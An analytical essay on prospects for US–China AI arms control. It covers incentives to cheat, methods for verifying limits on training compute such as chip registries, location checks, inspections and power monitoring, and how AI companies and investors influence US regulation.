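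### The comparison with climate agreements

Koonin, a former chief scientist of the oil company BP, thinks an AI treaty would fall short as climate agreements have. The agreements reached at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris all achieved far less than they aimed to. Some countries withdrew, some quietly revised their targets, and others reported compliance while emissions went on rising. He attributes this to the costs of cutting emissions, which fall at once on identifiable industries and workers, while the benefits arrive later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing. He thinks AI would be harder still, because cheating could give a state power over its rivals, whereas the gain from cheating on emissions was money.

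The climate comparison is useful on costs but weaker on the number of countries involved. Nearly 200 countries emit greenhouse gases, and most can cheat without changing the outcome much. Two countries account for nearly all frontier AI, so each can see that its choice matters and that the other will respond to it. Koonin also measures the climate agreements against their own targets. It would be fairer to compare emissions with what they would have been without any agreement, though that is harder to estimate.

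Koonin argues more broadly that nations comply with limits only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and he points out that signatories have repeatedly violated the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention against them. Yet hardly any state now admits to having such weapons, and scientists cannot openly build careers on them. A treaty can make a weapon rarer even if some members break it. Koonin grants that nuclear non-proliferation slowed the spread of the bomb, and many supporters of AI limits would be content with a similar slowdown.

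### The case for an agreement now

Ferguson, who like Koonin is at the Hoover Institution, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He wants the United States and China to reach a détente built on AI arms control. He argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on nuclear arms until it had caught up, but that China has reason to negotiate while it is behind, because being behind leaves it vulnerable to an American attack.

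Ferguson's main evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. It found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for up to 27 years. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months, and six months have already passed. Ferguson compares the interval to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He fears that China might use it to seize the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. He proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance, while it lasts, to keep models this powerful from spreading.

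That is a better explanation of why China might want a deal than of why the United States should. Ferguson argues that the United States is weaker than it acts. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and its armed forces could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost during the war with Iran. He concludes that an uncontrolled arms race with China is not in America's interest. His account of what Xi might do about Taiwan is conjecture, but his fiscal argument does not depend on it.

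Some evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments fear the same things. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) identifies four dangers that recur in the policies of the major powers: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Developers and officials in both countries have also begun to favour testing models for dangerous abilities before release. In May 2026, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

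Most of this concerns what companies may release and what third parties may obtain. Two governments can cooperate to keep a cyberweapon from terrorists while each still wants the best one for itself. Their shared fears therefore make a limited agreement on the spread of these capabilities more plausible, but do much less to make an agreement on what the two states may build plausible.

A stronger reason for mutual restraint would be that nobody can win the race safely. Miles Brundage argues, in the same collection as Kreps, that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as models improve. A state gains little if it wins by deploying a system it cannot control. The same reasoning turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game above.

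Fear of a shared danger persuades a state to hold back only if it expects its rival to do the same. A government that is sure its rival will race may reason that the dangerous system is coming anyway and that it would rather build it itself. Specialists also disagree about whether speed is the problem. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness looks hard to achieve, because racing states have good reason to hide their progress.

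### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control because they believe China would exploit it. They argue that Beijing favours limits partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty in the United States while the Communist Party would not enforce it in China. They also argue that China is behind, so slowing everyone else would help it catch up.

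The second reason is plausible, and Ferguson starts from the same fact. But a country that is behind would want limits whether or not it meant to keep them, so China's enthusiasm for talks doesn't show whether it intends to comply.

Dodge and Hochberg support the first reason with China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. None of these examples involves China breaking an arms control agreement. They do not examine China's record under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, all of which it has joined. They also acknowledge that other governments knew about Germany's violations and did nothing, so the German case supports a different lesson from theirs, that the failure was one of punishment.

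Dodge and Hochberg also cite Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model in 2025 to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The campaign is evidence of hostile intent, but it broke no AI agreement because none existed. Anthropic also has a stake, since it publicly favours measures that would keep Chinese competitors 12 to 24 months behind. Dodge and Hochberg state in a note that Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this example.

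China refuses to let outsiders inspect model weights and training, according to Chatham House, and this refusal is better evidence for the suspicion that it would cheat. A state that planned to cheat would refuse, but so might one that feared espionage, and American companies also keep this information secret. Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust the United States, which has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips.

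Dodge and Hochberg predict that China will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage. Taken literally, that would rule out any deal. If each state cared only about the gap between its payoff and the other's, mutual restraint and mutual racing would both be worth 0 and a lone lead would be worth 4. Cheating would then be worth 4(1 − *d*), which is more than compliance unless detection is certain. But a state with those preferences would not mind a disaster that hurt both countries equally, which is hard to reconcile with China's domestic precautions. The Shanghai AI Lab's framework, for example, requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release.

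If China does care about its own losses, an agreement doesn't require its good faith, because the detection threshold already rests on the assumption that each state will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so. Dodge and Hochberg's more serious claim is therefore that meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

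## Could anyone check that an agreement was being kept?

Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies mainly to rules on how people use a model. An agreement could instead limit how developers train models, and inspectors would then look for chips, buildings and electricity use. They would probably find a very large training run but miss a small one, and the run needed for any given ability keeps getting smaller. Even so, a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating in the simple model above.

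### Physical traces of weapons work

Koonin places dangerous technologies on a spectrum by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are at the easily detected end. A state that wants them needs enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph, and uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Its test explosions shake the ground and release particles into the air. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, relies on these signs. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded it for a time.

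Biological weapons are in the middle of the spectrum. A sophisticated laboratory may be enough to make them. But companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, large trials need animals or human subjects, and a state planning to release a disease may first vaccinate its own people. Koonin warns that AI is weakening these checks, for example by helping to design sequences that screening databases might not recognise.

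He puts AI at the far end because, in his view, inspectors would have nothing to inspect. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that handles advertising or weather forecasts, the main training methods are public, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts checking AI models with checking missiles under a 1987 US-Soviet treaty, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but had different warheads. Inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts could check against an objective standard, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the harm an AI model could do.

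Nuclear technology is also dual-use. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, depending on how long they run and how operators arrange them. But inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring how enriched the uranium is. By Shavit's count, 33 countries had nuclear power and nine had nuclear weapons. Inspection can therefore work on a dual-use technology if something measurable separates the permitted activity from the forbidden one. For AI training, the best candidate for that measure is the amount of computation used.

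### What a very large training run leaves behind

Several governments already use about 10^26 operations to mark out the most powerful models. According to the GCSP, the Geneva think tank, South Korean and Chinese texts refer to roughly that figure, as California's law does. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip:

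- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 × 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling ≈ 45 megawatts

That is more electricity than 30,000 American homes use on average, and the chips and their cooling equipment take up space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Facilities of that size need large cooling plants that few other buildings have. In the test behind this estimate, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The estimate rests on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

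Koonin gives the example of training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, which he says nobody could distinguish from running a weather forecast. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2,000 chips running for 90 days. He is probably right about a run of that size, but it is only one-sixteenth the size of the larger run. His description of AI as undetectable fits small and medium-sized projects much better than frontier ones.

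A satellite image shows only that a data centre exists. To learn whether the centre is training a forbidden model, inspectors would need information from inside the site or from its power supply.

### The same run a few years later

If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, and the run that took 32,000 chips takes about 1,200. The result depends heavily on the rate:

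| Yearly reduction in computation | Chips needed after three years | Power | Time until the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4,000 | 5.6 megawatts | 20 months |
| 3 times | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts | 13 months |
| 6 times | 150 | 0.2 megawatts | 8 months |
| 10 times | 32 | 45 kilowatts | 6 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of ability, estimates about six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about three from the falling price of running models, which is different from the cost of training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. Its author, Anson Ho,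 says his guess might change from one day to the next.

The rate may be even higher for developers catching up with an ability that somebody else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates it at about 60× per year. The paper comes from MIRI, an institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Distillation is one way to catch up with less computing. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, it preserved 97% of a language model's capabilities using 3% of the original computing budget.

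There is also reason to expect the computing needed for a given capability to fall more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer who uses a smaller run may therefore lose some of the efficiency gain that was supposed to make the smaller run sufficient. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 operations, but notes that this extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested.

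Even at a factor of two a year, it takes under two years for the run to become too small for satellites to find reliably. The disagreement about rates is mostly about how soon that happens.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the computation used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Inspectors could therefore keep spotting the first developer to reach a new ability but miss those who reach it two or three years later with less computation. A fixed threshold would also cover less and less of the danger. For that reason, one proposal reported by the GCSP is to review the 10^26 figure as algorithms improve.

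### Computation after the initial training

The sum above treats a model as the product of one long training run, but developers now use a growing amount of computation for post-training, in which they refine a trained model, often by rewarding it for solving problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training too limited to establish a trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes post-training and estimates a reduction of about 3.5 times a year, but part of its calculation relies on only two model families.

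Users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each answer. An inspector who looked only for large initial training runs would miss both kinds of improvement.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is meant to deal with this by setting separate limits for training and post-training, which Koopmanschap and Barten summarise as 10^24 and 10^23 operations. At the speeds assumed above, about 320 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. Satellites could not be expected to find so few chips, so a treaty this strict would have to track the chips themselves.

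### Keeping track of chips

Shavit's paper was an early attempt to design a complete system, and later proposals use most of its parts. Chips would record what they did, developers would keep evidence about their training runs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain. This tracking is essential because a record on a chip is no help if inspectors do not know the chip exists.

A **chip registry** would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and again whenever someone packages, sells or installs it. Inspectors could compare the registry with what they find in data centres. This is practical because a few companies dominate the industry. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments already collect some export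 records, but no international registry exists. Such a registry would reveal how much computing power each company, and perhaps each army, has.

A registry would work better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but have located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. If each were as fast as an H100, that would be enough for about 30 of the 10^26 runs at once. Nothing suggests that one organisation holds them all, but the figure indicates how large a hidden project might be.

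In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across several sites, which would make the size of any one building less informative.

**Location checks** can show whether a registered chip has left its permitted region. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, and light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the check reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing.

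This method has begun to be used outside the laboratory. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and will become compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips. A US bill that would require location checks on exported chips was still before Congress in November, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

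Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, put the cost of the servers for such a system at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also considers the method feasible but warns of significant shortcomings and calls for physical inspections to follow up the leads it produces. A chip can't respond while it is in a warehouse, for example, and the system depends on keeping the key secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. They re-identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

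A system run by Nvidia for the US government would not be enough for a treaty with China, because the Chinese government would have to trust the servers and the chip software, or be able to check them itself.

### Inspecting data centres from inside and outside

**Inspections** are the most developed method. The operator submits a site plan and an inventory with serial numbers. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the inventory, test whether the equipment works, photograph it and report any discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but invasive, and recommend them mainly for high-risk sites because inspections take so much labour. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin inspections immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors would see a data centre's layout and equipment, and might learn who its customers were.

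Cameras could reduce the number of inspection visits. The IAEA keeps its cameras in containers that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remotely controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. But inspecting only what a government declares is risky. In the late 1980s the IAEA concentrated on known facilities in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. It later began to assess a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need to take the same approach, because even a perfect inventory of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones.

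Inspectors who had no access to a declared site's computers could still use an outside power meter to tell whether the site was training a model. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Serving ordinary users produces a less regular pattern.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a way to detect training by tracking its rhythm in a datacentre's power use, even as that rhythm drifts. In simulations, five-minute tests detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, an innocent site would be wrongly accused about three times a day if a monitor treated every alarm as a violation, but watching for a whole day made much lower error rates possible. With a false-alarm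 rate of 0.1% per run, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective concealment tested. In small-scale training, that concealment also at least roughly doubled the computation needed.

These results are promising because a meter reveals little about the work. But all the power data were simulated, and the method detects a rhythm that some other kinds of computing share. It also can't tell a medical model from one built to break into networks.

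### Checking what the chips did

Shavit's **chip-based records** would give much more detail. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would select chips at random, match their snapshots to the transcript, and check that the declared training would have produced those weights. Developers could submit cryptographic fingerprints of this material instead of the material itself.

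Random sampling makes this design powerful. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and used 32,000 of them, or 3.2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check *n* chips, their chance of finding at least one of the 32,000 is:

1 − (1 − 0.032)^*n*

Checking 13 chips gives inspectors about a one-third chance of detecting the forbidden run, and checking 100 gives them a 96% chance. If the run used only 1,200 chips, they would need to check about 340 for a one-third chance and 2,700 for 96%. That is still manageable, so small runs would be much less of a problem for this method than for satellites. The difficulties are building records that a government cannot alter and making sure that the forbidden run did not use undeclared chips.

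Nobody has built a system for checking compliance with an AI treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for treaties, including meters on chips and proofs of training, were still at the research stage. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues see untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips. Devices attached to the cables between chips might be easier for both sides to inspect and could work with existing hardware, but engineers have not yet developed suitable ones.

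Inspectors could also **re-run declared work**. A data centre would keep records of how it used its chips, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs to check whether the results matched those declared. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

The accounts of chip use would have to become more exact as training runs needed less computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations uses 2.9 million of them, nearly a third, so rough accounts would expose it. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, the equivalent run three years later would use about 107,000 chip-days, or 1.2%. Even an honest operator might have trouble accounting for its chips that precisely.

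Re-running work also requires the developer's code, data and sometimes weights, which are companies' most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. They call this "a tall order", and no such centre exists.

### People and intelligence agencies

A large training project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers and regular interviews with staff. Both measures need no new technology and could reveal hidden data centres as well as misuse of declared ones. Their effectiveness is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Smaller projects involve fewer people, and staff in an authoritarian state may have more to fear from speaking. Interviews can also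 expose trade secrets unless the rules keep the questions narrow.

Intelligence agencies can look for secret projects without the other state's consent, using satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince other countries. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for verifying an agreement that restricts research itself, and puts detecting covert projects first among the tasks.

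| Method | What it can detect | Availability in December 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Missing or stockpiled chips | Partial export records | Ownership of computing power |
| Location checks | Chips outside a permitted region | In use for a small share of chips | Approximate location |
| Inspections | Differences between a site and its inventory | Available if states allow access | Layout, equipment, perhaps customers |
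| Outside power meter | Training at a declared site | Tested in simulation | Patterns of activity |
| Chip-based records | A chip's part in a training run | Research stage | Little by design, but weights if security fails |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of a run | Research stage | Code, data and weights, to a trusted site |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know about | Available | Whatever staff disclose |
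| Intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Available | Secrets of the state under observation |

Inspectors would learn most about a training run from methods that are generally the least developed and that need the kind of access China refuses. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most methods required years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until that research makes substantial progress. They also think that six largely independent kinds of evidence could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance, at least for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Koonin's, but governments have hardly begun to build such a system.

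### What checks on training would miss

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would mostly show how developers trained a model, not what it can do. States might therefore want to test each other's models directly. They would need to know that the model under test was the one in use, and that testing it would not let anyone steal it. Chips can already run approved code in a protected area of memory, which may help, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The tests are also immature.

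Copying is a harder problem. Shavit acknowledges that once a forbidden training run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, which a registry of data-centre chips would not cover. Inspectors would therefore have to find the training run before it finished, or reach the weights before anyone copied them.

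## How do AI companies and investors influence the people who write the rules?

Without binding international limits, AI developers are subject to national rules. Since the leading developers are American, decisions by Congress, federal agencies and a few state legislatures matter well beyond the United States. AI companies and their investors work hard to influence those decisions, and only part of this effort appears in public records.

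### From lobbying to advisory posts

In direct lobbying, a company's representatives contact decision-makers and argue for a particular result. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury between April and June 2026. Much of the work is explaining bills to people with little time to read them. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

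Lobbyists can also write a complete model bill for a legislator, as Anthropic did in effect when it published a legislative proposal on testing in June 2026, or suggest changes to someone else's draft. A single clause may decide what a law does. In *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, accuses Meta of trying to insert a clause into a Senate bill on children's online safety. Issue One says the clause would have given the industry complete immunity from claims about child safety and privacy.

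The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which holds stakes in more than 142 AI companies, including OpenAI, appears to have unusual influence over drafts of AI policy. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes it as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. A profile by the Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, cites Bloomberg reports that a16z helped shape a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. A former White House official also told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any AI proposal, though this is one person's account and a16z has no formal veto.

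Companies also pay other organisations to argue for them. The American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, ran more than 90 advertisements portraying a California bill on AI and children as an "education ban", according to Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*. The positions these groups take can make it hard to tell what their funders want. When Illinois considered an AI safety bill, SB 315, one group with a16z funding supported it while the American Innovators Network criticised it. A journalist quoted by the Revolving Door Project suspected that a16z was backing both sides to protect itself whatever the outcome.

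Research funding is a slower form of influence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that large technology companies had funded more than half of those whose funding they could trace. This money may have more effect on which questions researchers study, and on which experts without industry ties a legislator can find, than on researchers' conclusions. The finding doesn't show that it changed anyone's conclusions.

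People also move between companies and government. Sriram Krishnan spent four years as a general partner at a16z and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at a16z, became acting chief AI officer at the US health department and left for OpenAI in March 2026. Others become lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes successful new lobbying firms run by a former Google antitrust lawyer and a retired congressman. Governments would struggle to find people who understand frontier models if they never hired from the industry. But former investors may bring the industry's assumptions with them, and an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonise one.

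Executives can advise the government while keeping their company jobs. Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Oracle's Larry Ellison also have advisory seats. These advisers cannot make rules, but they can speak to the president and senior officials without a lobbyist.

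Companies can also influence regulators without persuading them, because few governments can test frontier models themselves. Regulators rely instead on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily, as Chatham House points out. The US government, for example, learned of December's cryptographic weaknesses because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell it. A company that holds the evidence of a danger therefore has some control over when a government can act on it.

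### What the lobbying filings show and omit

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending every quarter. The table gives the latest available figures for each of the main developers, the chip maker Nvidia and a16z.

| Organisation | April to June 2026 | Another period, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million in July to September 2026 |
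| Alphabet (Google) | $3.57 million or $5.3 million | $13.1 million in 2025 |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million or about $3 million | $9.36 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.1 million in 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $4.9 million in 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1 million in January to March 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No figure | $660,000 in January to March 2026 |

Where the table gives two figures, the lower comes from Axios and the higher from Issue One, which may count more subsidiaries or outside firms. The 2025 totals for Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI's earlier figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and a16z's comes from the Revolving Door Project.

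The third-quarter totals are less certain. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure should already include those fees. If POGO counted them twice but has the growth rate right, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

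AI companies' lobbying has increased steeply. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. Yet AI companies still account for a small part of all lobbying. Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the group's spending would be less than 2% of the $5.33 billion that LegiList counted for organisations of all kinds in 2025. Other industries lobby on AI too. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). However, filings give one total per client across all topics, so they don't show exactly how much a company spent on lobbying about AI.

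Higher spending can also be a sign that a company is in trouble. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the second quarter, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models.

The federal filings leave out a good deal:

- Lobbying of state governments. Technology companies and their associations spent at least $2.5 million in California's capital in the first half of 2025, the Tech Oversight Project found.
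- Advertising, research grants and election spending. Andreessen Horowitz has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate with them). That is eight times what the firm reported for federal lobbying over the three years to 2025.
- Most contact by executives. A person has to register only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time for a client. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida home, helping with appointments and policy. Trump had not yet taken office, so the disclosure law did not apply.
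- Results. A filing may name a bill, but it does not show which words a lobbyist managed to change.

### Olson, Stigler and Lindblom on business influence

Social scientists have offered several explanations of why businesses might get their way. They lead to different expectations about AI.

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $100 million each and spare 300 million people an expected $5 of harm each. The public would gain $1.5 billion and the developers would lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while no citizen has reason to spend more than $5 supporting it. Each citizen also has reason to let others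 pay, because the rule would protect everyone, including those who contributed nothing.

Olson's theory therefore predicts that developers will often defeat rules that would benefit the public, unless something organises their opponents. A professional association can organise people because they join it for other benefits, and it can then lobby on their behalf. This partly supports Koonin's expectation that doctors and farmers would resist limits on AI. A wealthy donor can also pay for a campaign that the wider public would not fund.

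The theory is less useful when the companies disagree. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

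George Stigler, another economist, expected companies to seek regulation as well as resist it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) he argued that an industry with enough political power will use the state to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors and hold back substitutes. In one test, he examined the weight limits US states set for trucks in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers used more trucks, and where railways, which competed with trucks on short journeys, had less business to lose to them.

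Stigler's work is the basis for much of the later writing on regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. It predicts that AI rules will exist but will suit established developers, so weak or absent rules are not enough to confirm it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for AI because large companies brought about the regulations in the first place. This is consistent with Stigler's view that industries often acquired regulation from the start.

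Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, put less weight on lobbying. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he observed that governments depend on private companies to invest, because investment brings the jobs, tax revenue and growth that help politicians win elections. A government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. Officials may therefore soften a rule before any company lobbies them. If Lindblom is right, AI companies should have the most influence where they invest heavily and could easily go elsewhere, and less over rules that hardly affect their investment.

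### Investment as influence

AI companies' investments in computing are far larger than their lobbying budgets. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion of capital investments worldwide in 2026, mostly in data centres and their equipment. Anthropic alone has committed to pay $895.4 billion for computing power over several years, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

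Spending on this scale affects national growth figures. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. These categories include much more than AI. The United States imports much of the equipment, and imports do not count towards its output. Furman added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries grow. Some of the growth would therefore have happened anyway, but a president looking at the figures would still hesitate to slow the companies making these investments.

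Promised projects can affect the debate over AI rules well before anyone builds them. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, whose companies planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years. Such an announcement gives a politician jobs to take credit for and a reason to want the project to succeed. It also lets opponents of a rule argue that the investment will go to another state or to China if it passes. Britain's government had pledged to regulate AI but, according to Chatham House, concentrated instead on attracting American investment and aligning its business environment with that of the United States. This fits Lindblom's account but doesn't prove that investment caused the change, since trade negotiations or doubts about the rules themselves could have had the same effect.

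The threat to move works better against some rules than others. A developer may move a planned data centre to avoid high taxes or a slow planning process, but it would still have to follow a rule that applies to every model sold in California unless it stopped selling there. Moving also becomes far more expensive once a company has built the data centre. Data centres have become unpopular with many voters, so companies can rely on them less to win goodwill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies should absorb the increases in electricity prices that their data centres cause.

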